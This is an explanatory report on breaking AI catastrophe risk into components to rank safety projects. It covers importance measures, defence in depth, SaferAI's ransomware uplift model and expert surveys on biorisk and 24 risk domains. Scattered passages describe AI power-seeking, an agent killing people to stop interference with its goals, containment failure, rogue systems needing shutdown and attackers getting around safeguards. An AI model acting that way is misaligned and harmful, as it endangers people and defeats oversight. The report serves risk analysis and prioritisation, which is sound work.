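A modeller can reduce the number of estimates needed by naming the shared cause. Suppose that ten components all depend on whether AI systems are easy or hard to control. A forecaster can give one probability for "hard" and two for each component, one per case, which makes 21 numbers instead of ten probabilities and 45 correlations. The forecaster also has to picture the hard world before estimating the later steps in it, which should make it easier to notice if those estimates haven't been updated. But the model then assumes that nothing else connects the components, and someone has to defend that assumption.

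## How does a decomposition show where effort would reduce risk most?

A decomposition lets a funder compare projects that act on different steps by how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe. For example, one project could make dangerous systems rarer, while another could help people contain them.

### Comparing projects in a single chain

To compare projects, a funder writes the total risk as a formula of its components and estimates how far a given budget could lower each one. Putting the lowered values into the formula one at a time shows how much each project would reduce the total.

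In Carlsmith's chain the formula is the product of six probabilities, and his 2021 figures give a total R of 5.1%. If a project lowers one component from p to p′ and leaves the others alone, then

fall in R = R × (1 − p′/p)

Because the components are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. That is true of Alignment Difficulty, which Carlsmith put at 40%, and of Catastrophe, which he put at 95%. So a component's size alone doesn't show where effort would reduce risk most.

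A cut of one percentage point reduces total risk more when it comes from a smaller component. Taking one point off a 40% component removes about 0.13 points of total risk, while taking one point off the 95% component removes about 0.05. But the smaller component is a worse target if it is much more expensive to reduce. If a point off the 40% component cost $5 million and a point off the 95% component cost $1 million, the second would remove about twice as much risk per dollar. The best project is the one that reduces a component by the largest proportion for its cost.

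Suppose a funder has three proposals, each costing $10 million, with these made-up effects:

| Project | Component | Change | Proportional cut | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Alignment Difficulty | 40% to 38% | 5.0% | 0.26 points |
| Stricter tests before deployment | Power-Seeking | 65% to 61% | 6.2% | 0.32 points |
| Plans for shutting down rogue systems | Disempowerment | 40% to 37% | 7.5% | 0.39 points |

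The shutdown plans lower the total most, even though the tests take the most points off their own component. Funding all three projects would lower the total by 0.90 points, slightly less than the last column's sum of 0.97, because each project acts on a risk that the others have already reduced.

The arithmetic is easy, but the "Change" column is hard to estimate because Carlsmith's probabilities contain no information about how much $10 million would change the probability of a step.

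### Importance measures

Engineers often want to know which components matter most before they have worked out what it would cost to improve each one. An *importance measure* is a number that shows how much the total risk depends on one component. *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering by Rausand, covers six such measures. Rausand warns that the literature doesn't always define them consistently. Three of them are enough to show how these measures can help with AI risk. Below, R is the total risk, and R(p = 0) is the total risk if the component could not happen.

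The Birnbaum measure is the rate at which the total changes as the component's probability changes:

Birnbaum = ∂R/∂p = R(p = 1) − R(p = 0)

The Fussell-Vesely measure uses the idea of a minimal cut set, which is a smallest combination of components that is enough to cause the top event. It is the probability that at least one cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the top event has occurred:

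Fussell-Vesely ≈ (sum of the probabilities of the cut sets containing the component) / R

Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the total would fall if the component became impossible:

Risk reduction worth = R / R(p = 0)

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report by Vesely, Davis, Denning and Saltos for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends risk reduction worth for choosing which features to improve. It pairs this measure with risk achievement worth, R(p = 1)/R, which helps identify the defences most important to keep.

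In a single chain, Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth treat every component alike. The only cut set is the whole chain, so every component has a Fussell-Vesely value of 100%. Making any one step impossible brings the total to zero, so risk reduction worth requires dividing by zero, and Rausand marks it as not available. (Rausand calls this arrangement a parallel structure, because all the parts have to fail. In a series structure, one failure is enough.)

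The Birnbaum measure does distinguish between the components of a chain. It equals the total risk divided by the component's probability (R/p), which on Carlsmith's figures is 0.128 for each 40% component and 0.054 for Catastrophe. But these values are again just the percentage points of risk removed by cutting each probability by one point. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a software manual, recommends Birnbaum when engineers can lower every component's probability by the same amount with the same effort. Nobody has shown that this holds for the steps towards an AI catastrophe.

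### Ranking the components of a two-route risk

The measures become more informative once there are branches. Suppose there are two routes to catastrophe, with made-up probabilities. On the loss-of-control route, a company deploys a dangerous system (20%) and its monitoring misses the problem (30%). On the misuse route, attackers get hold of a capable AI model (40%) and their attack works (10%). On either route, catastrophe follows only if the emergency response fails (50%). If the five components are independent, the total is

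R = 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)(1 − 0.4 × 0.1)] = 4.88%

| Component | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company deploys a dangerous system | 20% | 0.144 | 61% | 2.44 |
| Monitoring misses the problem | 30% | 0.096 | 61% | 2.44 |
| Attackers get a capable model | 40% | 0.047 | 41% | 1.63 |
| Attack works | 10% | 0.188 | 41% | 1.63 |
| Emergency response fails | 50% | 0.098 | 100% | no finite value |

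The emergency response matters most by Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth because both routes pass through it. The loss-of-control components come next because their route is more likely. The success of the attack ties for last place by these two measures but ranks first on the Birnbaum measure. Attacks rarely work in this example, so making them harder would reduce the risk only slightly. But if they always worked, the total risk would rise from 4.9% to 21.8%. The high Birnbaum value is therefore a reason to protect whatever now makes attacks difficult.

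These rankings alone don't show where to spend money, because the same sum may improve some steps more than others. Suppose $10 million could cut the chance of a failed response by a tenth, the chance of a dangerous deployment by a fifth, or the chance that an attack works by three-tenths. The total would fall by 0.49, 0.58 or 0.56 points respectively. Spending on the response would therefore reduce the total least, even though the response has the highest importance on two measures. Rausand's measure for this kind of comparison is *credible improvement potential*, the gain from bringing a component up to a realistic standard instead of making it perfect.

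The high rank of a shared component also depends on whether the two routes actually share it. Stopping an engineered epidemic requires vaccines and hospitals, while stopping a rogue AI system might require cutting off its computing power. If work on one doesn't help with the other, "emergency response fails" is two components under one label, and the table ranks it far too high.

Importance measures are still useful for deciding where to collect better data. Rausand suggests making rough estimates for every component, calculating the Birnbaum values, and then spending most of the research time on the components with high values.

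### Prevention, response and resilience

So far the funder has been looking for the single best project. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, argue that a large enough budget should usually go to several components at once. They divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

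p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g is the conditional probability that it then gets past response, and e is the conditional probability that it then gets past resilience.

Since this is a chain, they advise asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times. A probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. In their example, once a large asteroid has struck, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so money for a response at that stage would be wasted. They recommend strengthening only prevention, by scanning the sky for the asteroid and deflecting it, and resilience, by securing food supplies that would last through the aftermath.

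Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fund all three layers if each has a decent chance of working, because funding for each layer has diminishing returns. Once people have taken the cheapest opportunities in one layer, another becomes equally good value.

This argument for spreading the money holds only if each further halving within a layer costs more than the one before, which is a fairly strong form of diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every $10 million spent on prevention halves c and every $20 million halves g. Returns still diminish in percentage points, because the first $10 million removes half of the original c and the next $10 million removes only a quarter. But halving c always costs less than halving g, so prevention should get the whole budget, however large it is.

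A simple formula with that property is p(x) = p(0)/(1 + x/k), where x is the amount spent on a layer and k is the cost of its first halving. Each later halving costs twice as much as the one before. An extra dollar lowers the layer's probability by a proportion of about 1/(k + x), so the next dollar should go wherever k + x is smallest. Suppose k is $10 million for prevention, $20 million for response and $60 million for resilience. The first $10 million should all go to prevention, the next $80 million equally to prevention and response, and anything beyond that equally to all three. With $150 million, the best split is $70 million for prevention, $60 million for response and $20 million for resilience, which cuts the risk to about 1/43 of its starting value. Putting everything into prevention would cut it to 1/16.

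This agrees with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' own caveat that defence in depth tends to be best only when total spending is relatively large. A small foundation may do better by concentrating on one layer, especially if others already fund the rest.

Their examples also include an AI agent that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They note that a deliberate attacker may be able to anticipate survivors' plans and defeat them. If so, e for this risk could be close to 100%, as g is for the asteroid, and building shelters against it would be of little use. Their top event is also narrower than Carlsmith's. A shelter might save people from extinction but still leave them permanently without power over their future.

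### Models that include interventions

Several groups have built diagrams of AI risk that include possible interventions. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, which a user sets instead of estimating. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines an influence diagram with a fault tree. In this model, catastrophe requires six conditions, including that someone builds an AI system able to improve itself repeatedly, that containment fails, and that attempts to give the system safe goals fail. The diagram connects these conditions to five interventions, including review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI system.

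Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities in the model because they thought the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. A reader can use the model to see which conditions an intervention would affect, but not which intervention would help most.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger attempt, a software model that expands Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. It covers the possible routes to highly capable AI, how fast progress might be, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research might achieve, and how people might lose control of AI. Users can add probabilities to the model and use it to explore assumptions or support decisions.

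The safety-research part shows how such a model can include an intervention. The modellers assumed that one research programme would succeed only if it was finished before highly capable AI arrived, its systems could compete with less safe ones, and a system could pursue the training objective perfectly without causing harm. More investment speeds up the research, and a warning that highly capable AI is close can too. Because the research has to be ready in time, someone who expects highly capable AI soon will expect less benefit from a slow programme than someone who expects it in forty years, even if they agree about everything else.

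The MTAIR team found this part of the model particularly hard to build. For many research programmes, they couldn't find a clear account of how success would lower the risk, or a good way to represent work that produces useful insights but misses its main goal. They presented this part as much less finished than the others.

In a later MTAIR model, built around Carlsmith's six premises, users move a slider for each premise and see the probability after every stage. They can also load the estimates of reviewers of Carlsmith's report. To test the shutdown plans from the earlier table, a user would move Disempowerment from 40% to 37% and see the new total. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to split Alignment Difficulty into the chance that developers build misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. This would help set priorities, since a project could change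 one without changing the other.

Building such models by hand is slow. The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* presents a successor, AMTAIR, that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. A chapter on its design, *AMTAIR*, illustrates how a user might evaluate a law requiring safety certification before deployment. In its version of Carlsmith's argument, developers deploy a misaligned system 70% of the time. Certification lowers that to 10–20%, and total risk falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

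That is a reduction of roughly three-quarters, but nearly all of it comes from the assumption about the law. Lowering the probability of one step from 70% to between 10% and 20% lowers the total by 71% to 86%, whatever the probabilities of the other steps are. The example gives no independent evidence that certification would work so well, but it does let a sceptic see which number to question.

### What a ranking can miss

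Some projects change several components at once. Better tools for inspecting the internal workings of AI systems might make safe systems easier to build, help testers catch dangerous ones, and help emergency teams understand a failure. If the tools cut three components of a chain by 10% each, the total risk falls by 27%, which is more than if a project cut one component by 25%. A funder who ranks the components and then looks for projects aimed at the top one could overlook such tools. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point about good global governance, which strengthens defences against many risks without being aimed at any one of them.

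An intervention can also make one step less likely and another more likely. Barrett and Baum suggest that enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI but also help them create unsafe AI. In Carlsmith's chain, a method that cuts the probability of Alignment Difficulty by 20% might also make powerful systems more attractive to build. If that raises Incentives from 80% to 88%, the overall probability of catastrophe falls by 12% instead of 20%.

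People may also react to the intervention. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe a likely attack against fixed defences, while real attackers change tactics and defenders respond. Suppose the attackers in the two-route example have a second method that works 9% of the time. Blocking their first method completely seems to remove the whole misuse route and lower the total by 1.9 points, but if they switch to the second method, the total falls by only 0.2 points.

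AI developers can also react to safety improvements by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of competition between developers, built with Robert Trager. The group considers a breakthrough that would let every company align many of its systems with little loss of performance, and questions whether the systems they later deployed would be safer. Developers might respond by deploying more powerful systems, or by deploying them sooner. If the breakthrough halves the chance that each system is dangerous but companies deploy twice as many, the expected number of dangerous systems stays the same.

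Modellers can represent such reactions, for example by giving each time period its own components and adding rules for how attackers and defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds many more parameters to estimate and makes the results more uncertain. Modellers could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

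A route missing from the model has no importance value, so it attracts no money. The fault-tree experiment with car failures showed how easily even experts overlook missing branches. An omission can also change the ranking of the projects that are in the model. Suppose the two-route example lacks a third route, which has a 10% chance of reaching the emergency-response stage. Including that route brings the total risk to 9.4%. The $10 million emergency-response project then moves from last place to first, because it removes 0.94 points of risk, while the projects on dangerous deployment and attacks remove 0.52 and 0.51.

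### When models agree on the order but not the total

Jackson and colleagues partly answer the worry about unreliable totals. They point out that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order. They suggest that this agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either total. In their view, choosing between safeguards also requires less exact evidence than setting a legal limit on acceptable risk.

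Nuclear power provides a precedent. Critics disputed the accident probabilities in the US government's 1975 reactor safety study, but according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the study correctly found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident four years later began with a seemingly minor event. One success doesn't show how reliable such rankings usually are, and engineers in 1975 knew the parts of a reactor far better than anyone knows the steps to an AI catastrophe.

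When the steps form a single chain, people can disagree about the total risk and still agree on which project would reduce it most. If they accept that the three projects in the first table would cut their components by 5%, 6.2% and 7.5%, they will rank the projects the same way. This holds for both Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because each project reduces both totals by the same proportion. The AMTAIR thesis has a small piece of evidence that people can agree on a structure while disagreeing about numbers. Two people independently turned the same paper on AI risk into a diagram. They largely agreed on the causes and connections, but some of their conditional probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points.

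The agreement ends if people disagree about what the projects would do, and their reasons for different totals often lead them to disagree about that too. Carlsmith might expect a research programme to lower Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 36%, a cut of a tenth. Soares put a similar premise at 95% and might expect the same programme to lower it only to 94%. The superforecasters put Disempowerment at 5%. If they think governments would contain a failure anyway, they may expect extra shutdown plans to add little.

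When a decomposition has branches, the ranking of projects also depends on which route is likelier. In the two-route example, raising the chance that attackers' methods work from 10% to 20% would make misuse the likelier route. A project that cuts that chance by three-tenths would then reduce risk more than one that cuts dangerous deployments by a fifth, whereas before it reduced risk slightly less. Disagreement about which route is likelier matters less for work on a component that both routes share.

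A funder can look for such reversals by testing the same projects in several models and varying the numbers in each. If the projects' ranking stays the same, the funder can worry less about errors in the numbers that were varied. But modellers who draw on the same literature may all have left out the same route to catastrophe, and their agreement would then be misleading.

The order also doesn't determine how much to spend in total. A project that cuts the risk by 7.5% removes about 0.4 percentage points from Carlsmith's original total, 5.8 points from Soares's, and less than 0.02 points from the product of the superforecasters' medians. A funder whose budget is already reserved for AI safety could choose the same project in all three cases, but a government deciding whether to delay a useful technology would still need to know which total is most accurate.

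## Who has used decompositions to set priorities, and what did they find?

Several groups have broken AI risks into components and estimated each one. Most of these decompositions cover the harm people could do by using AI to carry out cyberattacks or start epidemics. The groups found that some steps and safeguards are better targets than others, but there is much less evidence that a funder, developer or government changed its plans as a result.

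SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built some of the most detailed decompositions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers measure harm in dollars per year instead of giving the probability of one catastrophe. They aim to estimate *uplift*, the increase in attackers' success, frequency or damage that AI assistance brings.

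### A ransomware attack in six steps

The SaferAI team began by choosing scenarios. Common classifications of attackers, targets and methods can combine in about 560 ways. The team kept nine, after dropping combinations that were unrealistic, rare, repetitive or unlikely to benefit from AI. In one of the nine, a gang of about ten people with $1 million in resources attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copies confidential files and encrypts the originals. It then demands money to restore the files and keep the copies private.

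Next, the team splits the harm into components:

annual damage = gangs × attempts per gang per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step in a chain. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. The ransomware model includes 11 of them. It leaves out keeping long-term access to the network, for example, because a gang that works quickly may not need it.

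The third step is to estimate a baseline for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. Criminals rarely disclose their failures, so the team drew the figures from court cases, surveys and security firms' reports. For the number of gangs, they started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators, and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right kind. They then kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt files, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

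The team estimated how many attacks each gang attempts a year in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. They put the chance that an attempt succeeds at 6.4% and the average damage per successful attack at about $815,000, most of it recovery costs and lost business. Multiplying the four components gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

To account for AI, the team needs indicators of what an AI system can do. Nobody has measured how often ransomware gangs succeed with a particular AI model, so the team uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team matches each component to the benchmark with the more relevant tasks. The match is sometimes poor, as the team admits, because neither benchmark tests anything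 like negotiating a ransom.

In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. Each expert imagines an AI system that can do a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimates, for example, the chance that a gang using it would get into the network. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. One such risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts. It also did this for the ransomware scenario, to compare the model's answers with those of the human experts.

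The last step is a simulation that draws a value for every component from the ranges one expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so it can't combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism the way Bates's simulation did. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave annual damage between about $9 million and $1.7 billion in 90% of draws. With AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

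### Where the cyber models found bottlenecks

The most common total in the simulation for the AI of 2025 was $103 million, which looks almost the same as the $102 million baseline. But the two figures aren't comparable. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each component, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided spread of simulated totals. The table below multiplies most likely values in all three columns, using the simulated experts' answers for the two columns with AI. SaferAI did not ask for new estimates of steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed, so the table leaves those unchanged. (Its first total differs slightly from $102 million because of rounding.)

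| Component | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can do every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Gang breaks in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Gang runs its own code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gang gains administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Gang spreads through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Gang encrypts files and blocks recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
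| All other steps succeed | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Annual damage | $104m | $246m | $555m |

Without AI, an attack is most likely to fail when the gang tries to run its own code on the company's machines, because antivirus software or monitoring may stop it. The AI of 2025 helps most at this step, which accounts for about two-fifths of the proportional rise in the chance of success. With the more capable AI, breaking in accounts for the largest share of the rise. Defenders could use these results to see which of their protections AI is likely to weaken first, but they would still have to find out what it costs to restore each one.

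In the table, the chance of running code falls from 61% to 60% when the AI becomes more capable. This can't be right, because a system that can do harder tasks can also do the easier ones. The simulated experts made several errors of this kind, while the human panel's estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks.

The human panel also expected far more uplift, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the attack steps, within 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower, so most of the gap in total risk must come from those quantities. Someone who trusts the human panel has more reason than the table alone provides to look for ways to limit the number of attacks, such as arrests or restrictions on who can use the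 AI.

No single bottleneck stands out across the nine scenarios. The AI of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of them, most of all for email fraud by amateurs, where it can research victims and write personal messages. It lowered the estimate in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained this by saying that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from the narrow ranges they gave. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. Each of the other components mattered a great deal in some scenarios and hardly at all in others, so a funder would have to choose a kind of attack before choosing a step.

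The answer also depends on what counts as a bottleneck. SaferAI looks at how often a step fails. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for steps that use at least a tenth of an attack's total resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. In the ransomware scenario, breaking in fails more often than spreading through the network, but each attempt to break in uses few of a gang's resources. Spreading through the network takes skilled people's time, so it could be the more important bottleneck when judged by resources.

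The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so an AI developer can't use them to estimate the benefit of better safeguards. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that an attacker gets access to the AI's dangerous capabilities because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, but they suggest adding a component for it. The models also leave out any new defences that companies adopt in response.

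If experts hear a description of an AI model and estimate only its annual risk, a defender can't use their answer to decide whether to spend money on patching software or on spotting malicious code. Their estimate of the total may still be better than one built up from steps, as a commenter guessed under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about SaferAI's approach, and it would take much less of their time.

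SaferAI's team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but thinks the models can already help with relative questions, such as which risks to work on first. Those answers also need caution, because the disagreement between the human and simulated experts affects how much the number of attacks matters compared with their success.

### Epidemics and the effect of safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked about safeguards directly. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on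 a test of solving laboratory problems.

The experts then considered two safeguards together. The first was mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might need to build a virus. The second was for AI developers to keep the most capable models under their own control and protect them against users who seek dangerous help. With both in place, their median estimate of the annual risk fell to 0.4%. On these figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of annual risk, and the two safeguards would remove 1.1 of them.

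The two safeguards act on different steps. An attacker needs both knowledge and materials, and an AI developer can restrict only the knowledge. Protections on one company's model don't stop an attacker from using a comparable model that anyone can download, whereas DNA screening works wherever the attacker got instructions. A government that expects capable models to spread therefore has a good reason to start with screening, even if it also wants developers to do more.

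Most of the experts in the study expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model already had. By the experts' reasoning, 1.5% was therefore an estimate of the risk in 2025 unless safeguards were in place, and preparations meant for the next decade were already late.

However, the probability of an epidemic in a world that has a safeguard may not show how much introducing the safeguard would change the risk. For example, governments might make screening mandatory only after a frightening incident, and a world with mandatory screening would then differ in other ways too. The respondents may have tried to ignore such differences, but it is hard to know how well they succeeded. A funder also needs a separate estimate of how likely a campaign for mandatory screening is to succeed.

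*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports expert estimates for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without help. When the experts assumed that an AI capability relevant to such attacks was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI concludes that AI companies should test for the capability. But the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so the estimates support spending on tests more clearly than on any particular remedy.

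### A list of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 domains of AI risk, from fraud and loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power. The study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025. Experts judged severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

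For each domain, the experts divided a probability of 100% among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. Of the figures given for the five most severe risks, the highest was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for centralization of power.

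The panel's threshold for catastrophic harm is much lower than Carlsmith's. The panel gave roughly a 17% chance of such harm from misaligned AI by 2030, while Carlsmith's 2021 estimates put the chance of at least ten times as much financial damage by 2070 at 13.5%. An expert could also judge that a harm met the panel's threshold without expecting any deaths or large financial losses. Someone who gave a high figure for false information may have been thinking of its effect on democracy.

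The experts then assumed that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and competition between developers, to 7%. All 24 domains stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power.

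These figures alone can't show which mitigation a funder should support, because the survey did not specify any. One expert may have imagined strict regulation and another a few voluntary tests. The largest falls were also in domains that started high and so had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they can't separate that effect from a belief among the experts that some risks are easier to reduce.

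When all the experts chose the three of 24 domains that worried them most, their answers were too scattered for a funder to claim that they agreed on one priority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Random choices would have given each domain 12.5%. Some choices also differed from the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

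A list of domains is useful for checking what a programme has left out. A foundation that supports only work on misaligned AI can see that experts in other areas are worried about power, employment and false information, and ask whether it has good reasons to ignore those concerns. The experts surveyed also gave the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Their answers on responsibility could help a funder decide whom to try to influence.

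But the domains overlap. Competition between companies could lead one to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use in a cyberattack. Experts could count that disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the 18 domains at 10% or more were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be 85% or higher. If they all described the same disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the combined probability, and they warn that the domains are probably correlated.

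In a causal chain, the same disaster would appear once, with competition, release and misuse as successive steps. A funder could then see that slowing the race might also reduce misuse, and that better computer security could prevent harm even if the race continued. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the chain before the analysis starts. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, doesn't cover unemployment or the centralization of power. A funder not committed to one area could start from the list, choose a few domains, and build a chain for each before comparing projects.

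### What the rules ask of developers

Developers of the most advanced AI models also have legal reasons to map how harm could occur. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to modelling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

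The Code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it is. The Code's definition of risk modelling refers to specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise, which a developer can do without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, using flowcharts from a hazard to the resulting harm. A developer could use such a flowchart to find a place for a safeguard, but would need estimates to decide which of two safeguards matters more. The Code also calls for risk estimation, but leaves the method open.

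California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The $1 billion figure is a hundredth of the financial loss in the 272-expert survey, so a developer can't use the survey's probabilities directly to meet the law. SB 53 also leaves most details of risk assessment undefined, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Two companies could therefore both follow the law and produce results that nobody can compare.

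Other industries have gone further. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al.) describes how a regulator could apply a similar limit to AI. Suppose the regulator allowed AI to add $500 million a year to ransomware damage. If the gangs in the earlier example caused a tenth of all such damage, their share of the limit would be $50 million. By the table's figures, the AI of 2025 adds $142 million to the damage these gangs cause, so developers would need safeguards that remove about two-thirds of the increase.

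Before a regulator could do that, somebody would have to choose the limit. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list this among the questions still unsettled for AI, along with who should build and audit the risk models and how to share the results. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The audit is important because a company that wants to release an AI model has a reason to choose low estimates, and with so little data an outsider may struggle to prove them wrong.

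### Has a decomposition changed a decision?

There are few clear public cases where a decomposition changed how money was spent or what safeguards were used. One of the better examples comes from Anthropic, which had specified in advance the kind of help with weapons that would trigger stricter protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, including stronger filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule that out.

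That decision depended on one component, whether the model could substantially help someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic did not need the total probability of an attack. Rules like this are common in developers' safety policies, and they let a company act before anyone has agreed on the other steps. But as Murray and colleagues object, a company that measures only capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

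Developers may also use decompositions privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to map misuse scenarios and identify the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it. A company could use the results to choose which requests to block or which tests to run. The published advice shows that the industry takes the method seriously, but it doesn't show how often the method has changed a company's decisions.

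The time experts need is one obstacle to wider use. If a risk model takes a month of experts' time and AI systems improve every few months, some of the estimates will be out of date soon after the experts finish. SaferAI has tried to solve this by using simulated experts, but the simulated experts' low estimates of uplift could lead a developer to spend too little on safeguards. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models.

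Among funders, the Future Fund came close to directly testing whether a change in its AI risk estimates would change its grants. In 2022 it ran the contest that Bates entered, offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its probabilities about AI, because it expected such a change to redirect its funding. The fund collapsed that November along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange connected to its donors, before it could show whether a lower estimate would have had that effect.

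## Which components can be forecast, and which forecasts are worth having?

The Future Fund expected to move its money if its estimates of AI risk changed. A funder like that needs evidence well before any catastrophe, and forecasts about components can provide it. But useful questions are hard to write, because they need both clear resolution criteria and answers that are evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

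### Turning a component into a question

Most arguments about loss of control include the component "AI systems seek power", but that wording is too vague for anyone to score a forecast of it. For example, if an AI agent rented extra computing power to finish a task its user gave it, two reasonable judges could disagree about whether it was seeking power.

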